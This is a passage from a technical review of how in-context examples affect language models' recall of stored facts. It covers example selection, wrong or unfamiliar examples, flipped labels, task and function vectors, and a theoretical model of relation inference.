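Similar examples help with classification because similar inputs tend to have the same label. For a test tweet about failing a maths exam, the program found another tweet on the same subject, and both were labelled negative. Similar factual questions usually have different answers unless they ask for the same fact, as the two *Supernatural* dates show. A large gain on classification is therefore not evidence that relevant examples help a model recall facts.

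*Knowledgeable In-Context Tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference, with improvements of more than 13% on text classification and 7% on question answering. The method selects examples by how relevant their knowledge is, but it also trains the model further and adjusts its predictions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of selection.

### Selection by topic coverage

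The nearest examples are often nearly the same as each other, so they may all repeat one piece of information and leave out another. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, therefore choose examples that together cover the topics a question requires. Their method, TopicK, scores an example d for a question x by

r(x, d) = Σ_t (required_t × covered_t) / known_t

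where the sum runs over topics. A small network estimates how much the question requires topic t and how much the example covers it. The last term is the model's accuracy without examples on training questions about that topic, so weakly known topics count for more. (Choosing examples by whether the model can answer them is a separate idea.) After each choice, TopicK counts only the additional coverage that another example would bring, and it also gives some weight to ordinary similarity.

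Kweon and colleagues illustrate this with a question asking what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. The topic "herbivore" has a requirement of 0.87 and a knowledge score of 0.75 for the model, Llama 3.2 1B. An example about herbivores covers the topic at 0.96, so the topic adds 0.87 × 0.96 / 0.75, or about 1.11, to that example's score. The topic "omnivore" adds 0.90 × 0.90 / 0.85, or about 0.95, to the score of an example about omnivores. TopicK chose an example about carnivores first, then the herbivore example, then the omnivore example.

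The herbivore example reveals the answer by stating that herbivores eat mainly plants. The other two define carnivores and omnivores, which would let a reader find the answer by elimination. With the three examples, the correct answer's perplexity fell from 2.87 to 1.37 (lower means the model assigns it a higher probability). TopicK looks for examples on topics that the question requires and the model has weak knowledge of, so it will tend to find examples that state the missing fact.

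TopicK does better than choosing examples by similarity alone on most tests. For Llama 3.1 8B with eight examples, accuracy on medical exam questions was 59.2% with random examples, 67.9% with the most similar ones and 70.2% with TopicK. On MNLI the scores were 46.4%, 66.3% and 68.1%. Type guidance can hardly explain TopicK's 11-point gain over random examples on medical questions that come with answer options, so the content of the examples probably helped. But Kweon and colleagues report no check for leaked answers, and a pool of exam questions may well contain several versions of the same question. All six of their datasets also provide fixed options or labels, so none tests whether a model can produce a fact unaided.

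### Selection studies from 2026

Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, controlled for leakage, though on mathematics and science problems. In one experiment, they gave a Qwen model the three solved maths problems most similar to each test question, drawn from a pool of 2,000 that they had checked did not overlap with the test set. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. When they varied how similar the retrieved problem was, examples helped only at a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, where the retrieved problem was nearly a duplicate and the gain was 12 to 13.5 points. A model 4.5 times larger gained 22.5 to 28.5 points from near-duplicates and nothing from less similar problems.

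Shekar and colleagues conclude that the model was finding the answer, not learning a method. Their result makes leakage a more plausible explanation for KATE's gains, but it does not establish that leakage explains the gains on factual questions. A related fact might help a model recall another fact, even if a related proof doesn't help it solve a new problem. Related facts that the model writes down before answering might help in the same way.

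*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that selecting examples by similarity works partly by steering a model towards inputs where its stored knowledge is already useful. When a test replaces factual words with meaningless strings, there is nothing for similarity to match, and this method does no better than random selection. On this account, relevant content matters only because it connects with something the model has stored.

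*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that selection can matter for a different reason. Its prompts consist of pairs with a question mark where the relation would be, and the answers are sports or people's names. The researchers drew examples either from an ambiguous pool or from one whose pairs identify the task, keeping the test questions and number of examples the same. Two large Qwen models did better with the identifying examples, and the difference generally grew with more examples. The two pools differ in how clearly their examples show what to look up, not in how similar they are to the question, so the result favours the relation view. Leakage could still affect the sports questions, because there are few common sports and one pool may contain the correct answer more often than the other.

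## Whether wrong or unfamiliar examples damage recall

The three views make different predictions about examples with false answers. "Albert Einstein was born in 1872" is off by seven years, but it still shows that the answer should be a year. If examples only signal type and format, this sentence should work as well as the true one. If examples identify the relation, the effect of a false answer depends on the rest of the prompt. The words "was born in" state the relation even when the year is wrong, but in a bare list of names and years, a model can identify the years as birth years only if they match the ones it has stored. If examples help by supplying relevant content, false content should help less.

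An example about an unfamiliar person is a different case. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model predicting birth years gives Einstein's true year a probability of 0.6 and each of 100 other years 0.004. If the years in the list were arbitrary, each of these 101 years would have a probability of about 0.01.

| Pair in the list | Probability if the list gives birth years | Probability if the years are arbitrary | Evidence about the relation |
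|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein 1879 (true) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 to 1 for birth years |
| Einstein 1872 (false) | 0.004 | 0.01 | 2.5 to 1 against birth years |
| Invented person 1872 | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |

The relation view therefore predicts that a false year for a familiar person does more harm than any year for an invented person, while the type view predicts that all three pairs work equally well.

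### Random labels in classification

The best-known test of this kind, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used classification and multiple-choice tasks rather than factual recall. It covered 26 datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers put 16 examples in each prompt, with either their correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

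With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the researchers also tried examples with only wrong labels. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from examples in multiple choice, although its classification score fell by nearly 10%. Other changes generally did more damage. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and leaving out either the texts or the labels lowered them to about the level reached with no examples.

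These results fit the type view, but none of the tasks required a model to generate an answer from memory. Some of the multiple-choice questions were about science, so stored facts mattered, but the models only had to rank the options. The researchers expected free generation to behave similarly and left it for later work. They explained that such a test needs wrong outputs with the same overall distribution as the correct ones. This is easy with facts from a single relation, because shuffling the birth years in a list of people pairs them with the wrong years but keeps the same set of years.

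*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objects that the averages hide large differences between datasets. Its researchers tested GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of examples with correct labels)

The slope β₁ was about 0.3 on average, so going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by as much as 80 points. One label is much more common than the other in that dataset, so swapping labels also changes how often each appears. But when the researchers balanced the labels in several such datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX.

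Slopes were lowest on tasks the models could barely do. A model that is close to chance with correct labels has little accuracy to lose, so including such tasks makes wrong labels seem less harmful than they are. Prompts that described the task in more detail reduced the slope without reducing accuracy, which suggests that correct examples matter less when the prompt explains the task.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across six two-label tasks. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance, and small models barely changed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also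 reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels.

A score of 22.5% is far below chance, so text-davinci-002 had mostly adopted the reversed labels. Its answers counted as errors only because the researchers scored them against the original labels. Training on instructions made models less likely to adopt reversed labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the version trained to follow instructions, did not fall clearly below chance at any size.

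### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain the conflicting results by separating two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the examples themselves.

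If a model only recognises the task, it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

P(y | x, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = P(y | x, all the xᵢ, all the yᵢ)

Here x is the new input, y is its label, and the xᵢ and yᵢ are the examples' inputs and labels. Film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough to show that the task is judging sentiment, even if every label is wrong.

The researchers measured recognition by giving the examples random labels. To measure learning, they removed any description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so a model could succeed only by using the input-label pairs. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets.

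Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the researchers added examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary numbers was poor in small models but rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with the numbers as with the correct labels in words.

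The distinction explains much of the disagreement over random labels. Most of the experiments in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters, conditions in which recognition contributes more than learning. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

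Factual recall falls between recognition and learning. The model has to use the example pairs, but only to choose a relation it has already stored. It can't work out a person's birth year from a rule learned from other people's birth years. Recognition in Pan and colleagues' strict sense isn't enough either, because a set of names and a separate set of years don't show how the two are related.

Wu and colleagues classify pair lists as task learning and full sentences as task recognition. The label "task learning" is misleading if it suggests that the model learns a new relation from the list. Pan and colleagues offer a better description of pair lists: models may match the pattern in the examples to concepts from training, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition.

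### Wrong birth years in sentences and lists

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the physicist Peter Grünberg, whose birth year Llama 2 7B gave correctly after four true pairs but not after one. They also tried false birth years and people the model did not know, in sentences and in lists.

| Examples before Grünberg's name | Year given after full sentences | Year given after a pair list |
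|---|---|---|
| True | 1939 (two examples) | 1939 (four examples) |
| False | 1939 (two examples) | 2007 (four examples, three of them false) |
| About unknown people | 1939 (two examples) | 2022 (four examples) |

The sentences all had the form "Albert Einstein was born in 1872", and the model gave Grünberg's correct birth year whether the examples were true, false or about unknown people. Without any examples, it also gave the correct year but put a city first, answering "Munich in 1939". "Born in" can introduce a place or a date, so the examples changed the form of an answer the model could already give, as the type view predicts.

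When the list contained false years, the model again answered 2007, the year of Grünberg's Nobel Prize. One of the four pairs was still correct (Stefan Hell, 1962), but that was not enough to make the model give a birth year. When the list contained four unknown people, the model answered 2022, neither Grünberg's birth year nor his prize year. The relation view explains both failures, since neither list gave the model enough familiar pairs to identify the relation.

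These prompts illustrate the idea but do not test it, because they cover one person and one model. The sentences and lists also contained different numbers of examples and different false years. For instance, Kobilka was born in 1955, but his birth year was given as 1965 in the sentences and 1927 in the list.

### Replacing 40 of 200 pairs

Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with the list of 200 Nobel laureates, on which Mistral 7B's probability for each correct birth year had levelled off at about 0.85. They replaced 40 of the pairs, either at random positions or in one block.

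In one version, the replacements were invented people with invented birth years. Mistral gave those years probabilities close to zero, but its probabilities for the real laureates around them hardly changed. In the other version, the 40 pairs kept the names of real laureates but changed their birth years. This sharply lowered the probabilities of correct years elsewhere in the list. Both results held whether the replacements were scattered through the list or placed in a continuous block, and Wu and colleagues report similar results for Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Pythia 12B.

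The type view can't explain this difference, because both kinds of replacement pair a name with a plausible year. Mistral must have responded to the conflict between the altered years and the years it had stored. The result is evidence that the model uses its knowledge of the people in the examples, not only of the person in the question.

However, the false pairs may have lowered the probabilities without hiding the relation. With the invented numbers from the start of this section, each true pair favours birth years by 60 to 1, and each false pair counts against them by only 2.5 to 1. A list with 160 true pairs and 40 false ones would leave almost no doubt that the relation is birth years.

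The model may instead have predicted further errors in the list. If a fifth of a list is wrong, a good predictor should predict that about a fifth of the remaining entries will be wrong too. The model's probability for a correct year would then fall from 0.85 to about 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, even if its recall of birth years were unchanged. A much larger drop would indicate that false pairs interfere with recall. Wu and colleagues show the drop in plots but don't give its average size.

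The probability of a correct year can fall from 0.85 to 0.68 while that year remains the model's first choice, so accuracy would not change. To show that the model recalled fewer facts, the researchers would need to repeat their 100-option test with false examples in the list.

### Examples the model can already answer

Unlike the invented laureates, most unfamiliar examples in practice concern real people and have correct answers. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, compared examples of this kind with ones that the model could answer by itself. They mainly used three datasets whose questions have several correct answers:

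- AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions from Natural Questions, with about three answers each. "Who is the president of South Africa now?", for example, has a different answer for each period.
- QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films that Scott Z. Burns wrote, and averages about 13 answers per question.
- QUEST asks for sets of Wikipedia subjects, such as Mary Stewart's novels, and averages about 11.

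The score for each question combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answers that it gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one case, Llama 2 listed four Mary Stewart novels. All four were correct, but the answer key has 14 novels, so precision is 1, recall is 4/14, and F1 is about 0.44.

Lee and colleagues sorted the training questions by having the model answer each one after seeing the five most similar training questions with their answers. They called a question unknown if the model's answer had an F1 score of 0, half-known if the score was about 0.5 and known if it was 1. For QUEST, too few answers scored 1, so they treated the highest-scoring questions as known.

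Known questions might help only because they resemble the test questions more closely. To control for this, the researchers computed each training question's average similarity to the others and kept only the questions whose average was near the median. They drew sets of five examples from these questions and used each set for the entire test. They averaged the results over four sets of each kind, or two for the known and half-known examples in QUEST.

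| F1 (%), Llama 2 13B / GPT-3.5 | AmbigQA | QAMPARI | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 18.0 / 20.0 | 10.3 / 15.0 | 3.4 / 6.0 |
| Unknown | 17.2 / 20.3 | 10.9 / 14.8 | 3.7 / 5.7 |
| Half-known | 18.5 / 21.6 | 11.3 / 15.5 | 4.0 / 6.3 |
| Known | 18.3 / 21.3 | 9.8 / 15.3 | 3.9 / 5.4 |

The paper's abstract states that unknown examples reduce performance, but they did better than random ones in three of the six comparisons and better than known ones in two. The introduction makes a more cautious claim, that there was no "clear winner" between known and unknown examples.

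Half-known examples scored highest in all six comparisons and on two further sets of questions from QAMPARI and QUEST, but they beat random examples by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. On a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching words, known examples did slightly better than half-known ones in two of the six comparisons.

Many of the differences were statistically significant, but Lee and colleagues ran the significance test on only one randomly chosen set of examples of each kind. A significant result means that the difference between those two sets would probably hold for other test questions. Another five unknown examples might still score differently, and a difference of about a point could easily depend on which five the researchers drew.

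Known examples may also have differed in ways the similarity control did not cover. A model gets an F1 of 1 only if it gives every correct answer and no wrong ones, which is much easier for a question with two answers than for one with 14. The known examples therefore probably had shorter answer lists, which could teach a model to stop listing answers too early. That might explain why known examples gave Llama 2 its lowest score on QAMPARI, where most questions have many answers.

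Lee and colleagues suggest that half-known examples encourage a model both to use what it has stored and to make educated guesses. They found the same ranking on school maths problems and on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, each answer is either right or wrong, so the half-known set contained three known examples and three unknown ones.

| Accuracy of Llama 2 13B (%) | Unknown | Random | Half-known | Known |
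|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 33.1 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.2 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| SNLI (the same task) | 62.7 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 68.6 |

Unknown examples lowered scores by nearly 7 points on the two sentence-pair tests, much more than on the factual questions. The sentence pairs a model gets wrong may be unusual or badly labelled, which would make them poor illustrations of the task. A fact the model doesn't know can still be a good illustration of how to answer a factual question.

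### Familiar answers and their order

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the answers but not the example questions. If an example asks who was president of the United States, both a famous president and an obscure one are correct answers. The researchers showed only one answer per example and chose it by how familiar it was to the model, measured by perplexity:

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

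P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's n tokens, so a more familiar answer has a lower perplexity. For example, an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.32 has a perplexity of 2.5.

F1 tended to rise on all three datasets as the answers in the examples became more familiar. This is better evidence than the comparison of example sets, because the questions stayed the same. But the examples were the five training questions most similar to each test question, so a well-known answer to one of them is more likely to be correct for the test question too. Familiar answers may also prompt the model to give the best-known answer to the test question, which is more likely to be right, while obscure answers may steer it towards a lesser-known one.

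When each example listed all of its answers, their order affected the order of the model's own answers. About 94% of neighbouring pairs of answers in Llama 2's output were in alphabetical order after examples with alphabetical answers, compared with 51% to 59% after examples with randomly ordered answers. Llama 2 also gave about 1.5 more answers per question after the alphabetical examples, but its answers were not consistently more accurate.

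Putting the most familiar answers first raised F1 slightly. When the researchers ranked answers by perplexity, Llama 2 scored 20.6 on QUEST's test questions with the most familiar first, 19.9 with a random order and 19.4 with the least familiar first. The gain came mostly from finding more of the correct answers. On AmbigQA, where there are only a few answers to arrange, the differences were not significant. The benefit also disappeared when the researchers used random examples instead of similar ones.

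Llama 2 tends to give its highest-confidence answers first, even after randomly ordered examples. Examples that also put high-confidence answers first may therefore work because they don't lead the model to start with low-confidence names, although the experiment does not establish this.

### Two results on unknown examples

Wu and colleagues found that unknown examples did almost no harm, while Lee and colleagues found small effects in both directions. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this, including how many familiar examples the prompts contained. In the list of 200 laureates, 160 familiar pairs remained, which is more than enough to identify the relation. Lee and colleagues' unknown sets had no familiar examples, and neither did the Grünberg list about four unknown people, where the model failed completely.

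Lee and colleagues' prompts avoided that kind of failure because every example was a full question. "Who is the chairman of the Federal Reserve?" makes clear what to look up, even if the model can't name anyone who has held the post. If the relation view is right, unknown examples should do little damage in these prompts, and the differences of about a point are consistent with that.

"Unknown" also means different things in the two studies. One uses invented laureates, about whom the model knows nothing, so no birth year can contradict what it has learned. Lee and colleagues use questions about real subjects, to which the model had given only wrong answers. The correct answers in their examples may therefore conflict with the answers the model would give, and affect it much as false answers do.

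Finally, the same change can affect the probability of a single birth year and the F1 of a list of answers differently. F1 depends partly on how many answers a model gives, and examples can change that number without affecting recall of any particular fact. A direct comparison would use lists of pairs about real but obscure people, vary the number of familiar pairs, and measure accuracy on the same questions throughout.

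### One wrong example among many

A few false examples can do a lot of damage when a model has no other information to rely on. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this with two tasks that a model can't solve from stored knowledge. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. After "8 ? 6 = 14" and "9 ? 4 = 13", for example, the answer to "6 ? 3" should be 9. In the other, the model has to learn from examples what a made-up word means, such as "zandolex" for purple.

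The researchers gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to eight examples and changed one to follow a different rule. This lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. The researchers told the models to think step by step, which gave them a chance to notice the conflict before answering.

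In the arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3 4B's new errors and 71% of Llama 3.2 3B's followed the rule in the one wrong example. Random errors would match that rule about half the time, because there are only two wrong operations to choose from. The models therefore seem to have given a single example far too much weight.

This is relevant to factual recall only by analogy. In a list of pairs, as in the arithmetic task, the model has to infer what connects the two parts of each pair. But a false birth year such as "Einstein 1872" doesn't usually suggest another relation for the model to follow. "Einstein 1921" in a list of birth years might do more harm, because 1921 is the year of his Nobel Prize. Wu and colleagues altered the years without separating these two kinds of error.

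### Choosing examples

The safest precaution against wrong examples is to state the relation in the prompt. Llama 2 still gave Grünberg's correct birth year despite false years in the examples when the sentences included "was born in", and more detailed prompts made models less sensitive to wrong labels in classification. The evidence on factual recall comes from only one question, but stating the relation takes almost no effort.

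If the prompt is a bare list, it is worth checking that the answers are correct, and especially that none belongs to a neighbouring relation. Obscure subjects are less of a concern if the list also contains plenty of familiar ones. In a list of only four or five pairs, most subjects should be ones the model is likely to know.

With full questions, sorting examples by what the model knows is probably not worth much effort, because it requires running the model on the whole training set for a gain of about a point. Choosing examples similar to the question made a much larger difference in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On QUEST, Llama 2 scored 3.5 with random examples and 19.9 with similar ones, although some of that gain may come from examples that contain the correct answers.

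## How a transformer gets from examples to a stored fact

Mistral's response to false birth years suggests that models compare examples with stored facts. Other researchers have looked inside models to find out how examples lead to an answer.

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of the facts. The model uses the hidden state at the last token to predict the next one.

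To continue "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a model has to infer that the relation is "capital" and then retrieve Peru's capital from its weights. The Bayesian formula for the relation view has one factor for each of these steps. If a real model also performs them separately, researchers should be able to take the relation inferred from one prompt and use it in another.

### Moving a relation between prompts

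Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this with seven models. They illustrate the method with the colours of foods:

1. They gave the model "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The plum is a dummy query, and its answer doesn't matter.
2. They copied the hidden state at the last arrow from one of the middle layers. They call this copy a task vector.
3. They gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector, at the same layer.

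The model should then answer "Yellow". The task vector comes from a prompt that never mentions corn, so the fact that corn is yellow has to come from the weights. "Corn →" alone doesn't specify that the answer should be a colour, so that information has to come from the vector.

Across 18 tasks, models given a task vector instead of examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Four of the tasks required recalling stored facts.

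| LLaMA 13B, accuracy | No examples | Task vector only | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Person → native language | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Place → continent | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Place or person → religion | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Capitals provide the cleanest evidence because examples about other countries don't contain the correct answer. There are only a few continents and major religions, so the vectors for those tasks may have carried the correct answer from the examples. For capitals, a single vector conveyed nearly everything the examples contributed. But the score of 0.17 comes from prompts like "France →", so the comparison doesn't show that examples work better than a clear question.

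Hendel and colleagues also tested whether a model still uses the examples when they remain in the prompt. They included examples that turned verbs into the past tense, then inserted the vector for turning verbs into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time, so it relied mainly on the vector. They did not test this with two factual relations.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples and works like one representative example. If so, a task vector may work well for capitals, where one good example makes the relation clear. It may work less well for relations that take several examples to identify, as the birth-year relation did for Llama 2.

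### Type and relation in function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output while a model read correct examples of a task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, which broke the link between subjects and answers, and put back one head's recorded output at a time:

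effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled examples, head's output restored) − P(correct answer | shuffled examples)

In GPT-J, the task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads with the largest effects, out of 448. Given the words "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese. When the vector for capitals was added to its hidden state, it continued with Amsterdam instead.

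The shuffled examples still show the type and format of the answers. The table gives averages over six tasks, and the test included only queries the model had answered correctly after ten correct examples.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Shuffled examples | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| No examples, function vector added | 57.5 | 83.8 |
| Shuffled examples, function vector added | 90.8 | 96.5 |

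Type and format therefore seem to account for a substantial part of what the examples contribute, but less than half in both models. This estimate is rough because shuffled pairs may push a model toward wrong answers, and because only one of the six tasks, capitals, tests factual recall in the usual sense.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a function vector is just a list of likely answers. Decoding a hidden state gives probabilities for words, and the vector for capitals decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built new vectors that matched the originals only on their 100 most probable words, and used those instead.

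| Accuracy without examples (%) | Function vector | Vector rebuilt from 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 83.2 | 58.1 |
| Singular → plural | 47.0 | 23.3 |
| Word → opposite | 48.2 | 4.8 |
| English → French | 44.7 | 4.8 |

The likely words alone were almost useless for opposites but enough to recover most of the original accuracy for capitals, although the capitals result varied a lot between runs. This makes sense because a country has only one capital. If the subject is Peru and the answer must be a capital city, there is little left to infer about the relation. Capitals, the favourite example in this research, are therefore a poor choice for separating type from relation.

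Another experiment tested whether GPT-J could give the capital of the last country in a list. With ten examples, it got 32% right. Todd and colleagues then added the vector for copying the last item to the vector for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With this combined vector and no examples, GPT-J got 60% right. It had evidently stored many capitals that it failed to give when shown the examples, which suggests that it had trouble inferring the task rather than retrieving the facts.

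Later work suggests that these vectors depend on the prompt's format as well as the relation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and categories, from open-ended prompts in two languages and from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to 0.

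The format also affected the model's answers. Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that asked for the opposite of "salty" but also contained examples of translation into French. A function vector from English prompts made "sweet" much more likely, while one from French prompts made pieces of French words more likely instead. A vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

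They found other attention heads whose outputs depended more on the relation than on the format. Vectors built from these heads made "sweet" more likely whatever format they came from, but generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. So the heads that represented the relation most consistently were mostly not the ones that most influenced the answer. In these models, the signal that examples produce contains both format and relation, so neither alone describes it fully.

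### Retrieving the answer

After a model has inferred the relation, it has to retrieve the fact. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes how models recall capitals. The hidden state at the last token first represents the country, and a later layer adds an update that makes it represent the capital. The country is like the argument of a function, and the update is like the function.

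The pattern disappears when the prompt already contains the correct capital, because attention heads can then copy it. Copying and recall therefore seem to take different routes through the model. In principle, researchers could use this difference to check whether a similar example helped a model recall an answer or just supplied one to copy.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads that carry the country's name to the last token. One head also does part of the retrieval. When the researchers decoded its output, they found correct capitals among the five most probable words. That head was mostly inactive in tasks that didn't involve countries.

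These studies describe retrieval for one relation that models recall well. They don't explain how a list of example pairs leads a model to use the relation "capital" rather than, say, "largest city".

### A memory that completes triples

Huang and colleagues built a model small enough to analyse mathematically, with one attention head followed by a feed-forward layer that stores facts as triples. Given any two members of a triple, the layer returns the third, so it can find the answer from the subject and relation, or the relation from the subject and answer.

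The memory works by counting matches. Every subject, relation and answer has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. For each subject and answer that belong together, the memory has a unit that responds to that pair and outputs the relation. Other units respond to a subject and relation, or to a relation and answer. A unit's response is the square of the number of inputs it matches, so it is 4 if the unit matches both inputs and 1 if it matches only one. After the memory adds up the responses, the missing member of the triple scores 4 and nothing else scores more than 2.

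When a prompt contains two examples, the model uses this memory twice. First, it identifies the relation from the examples and records it. Then it combines that relation with the subject of the question and looks up the answer.

### An example with three people

Suppose six relations link Ann, Ben and Cara to Rome, Oslo and Lima, one for each way of matching the people with the cities. The prompt is "Ann Rome, Ben Oslo, Cara", followed by an end marker. The correct relation is "born in", so the answer is Lima.

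The attention head gives each of the six tokens in this prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The memory then scores each relation by how well it fits the weighted mixture. If v₁ to v₅ are the weights on Ann, Rome, Ben, Oslo and Cara, two of the scores are

born in: (v₁ + v₂)² + (v₃ + v₄)² + v₅²

works in: (v₁ + v₄)² + (v₂ + v₃)² + v₅²

because "works in" pairs Ann with Oslo and Ben with Rome. The last three columns of the table give the scores under three ways of distributing attention.

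| Relation | Ann | Ben | Cara | All six tokens equally | The two pairs equally | First pair twice as much as second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in | Rome | Oslo | Lima | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| Works in | Oslo | Rome | Lima | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lives in | Rome | Lima | Oslo | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Studied in | Oslo | Lima | Rome | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| Married in | Lima | Rome | Oslo | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
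| Holidays in | Lima | Oslo | Rome | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

Before fine-tuning, the model attends equally to all six tokens and can't distinguish any of the relations. During fine-tuning, it first learns to ignore Cara and the end marker. This leaves a tie between "born in" and "works in", because an even mixture of Ann, Rome, Ben and Oslo doesn't show which person goes with which city.

To break the tie, the model has to attend more to one pair than to the other. The difference between the two scores is

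2 × (v₁ − v₃) × (v₂ − v₄)

which is positive if Ann and Rome both get more weight than Ben and Oslo. With weights of 1/3 on each member of the first pair and 1/6 on each member of the second, the correct relation leads by 0.056. The model magnifies such gaps when it converts scores into probabilities. With one of the settings in Huang and colleagues' experiments, this lead would give "born in" a probability of about 99%.

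The researchers call this pairwise attention and prove that fine-tuning leads to it in the three-subject case. The two members of each pair get equal weight, but different pairs get different weights. It doesn't matter which pair gets more, and a small random change added to the weights during fine-tuning decides which one does.

The example also shows why a second pair can be necessary. "Ann Rome" fits both "born in" and "lives in", and "Ben Oslo" rules out "lives in". Huang and colleagues assume that two pairs always identify a single relation, but with real facts they often don't. Many people were born, worked and died in the same city, so even ten pairs may fit several relations.

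With only three people, "works in" also gives Lima for Cara, since the other two cities are taken, so a model could answer correctly using the wrong relation. With more people and cities, the wrong relation would often lead to a different answer.

### How little fine-tuning the model needs

In experiments with this kind of model, eight fine-tuning sequences were often enough to infer the relation with high accuracy on new prompts. Huang and colleagues also prove that the number of sequences needed grows much more slowly than the number of stored facts. The memory already contains the facts, so the model only has to learn how to read the prompt. In the theoretical version, learning this means adjusting 13 numbers that control how much attention each position gets. These numbers aren't tied to any particular person or city, so what the model learns from one set of names works for others.

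The fine-tuning sequences also gave the model unusual help by including the correct relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the model gives all three cities in the three-person case the same score however it distributes its attention, so it can't get more than a third of the answers right. A model with many layers could infer the relation in earlier layers and retrieve the answer in later ones, without needing the relation in the sequence. Task vectors, which worked best when taken from the middle layers, suggest that large models do something like this.

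The main theory uses a hand-built memory. In further experiments, the model learned its own memory from facts, and pairwise attention still appeared. But these experiments used only eight subjects, and no two subjects had the same answer for a given relation, whereas subjects often share an answer in real relations such as religion or citizenship.

### A model that knew facts but could not use bare pairs

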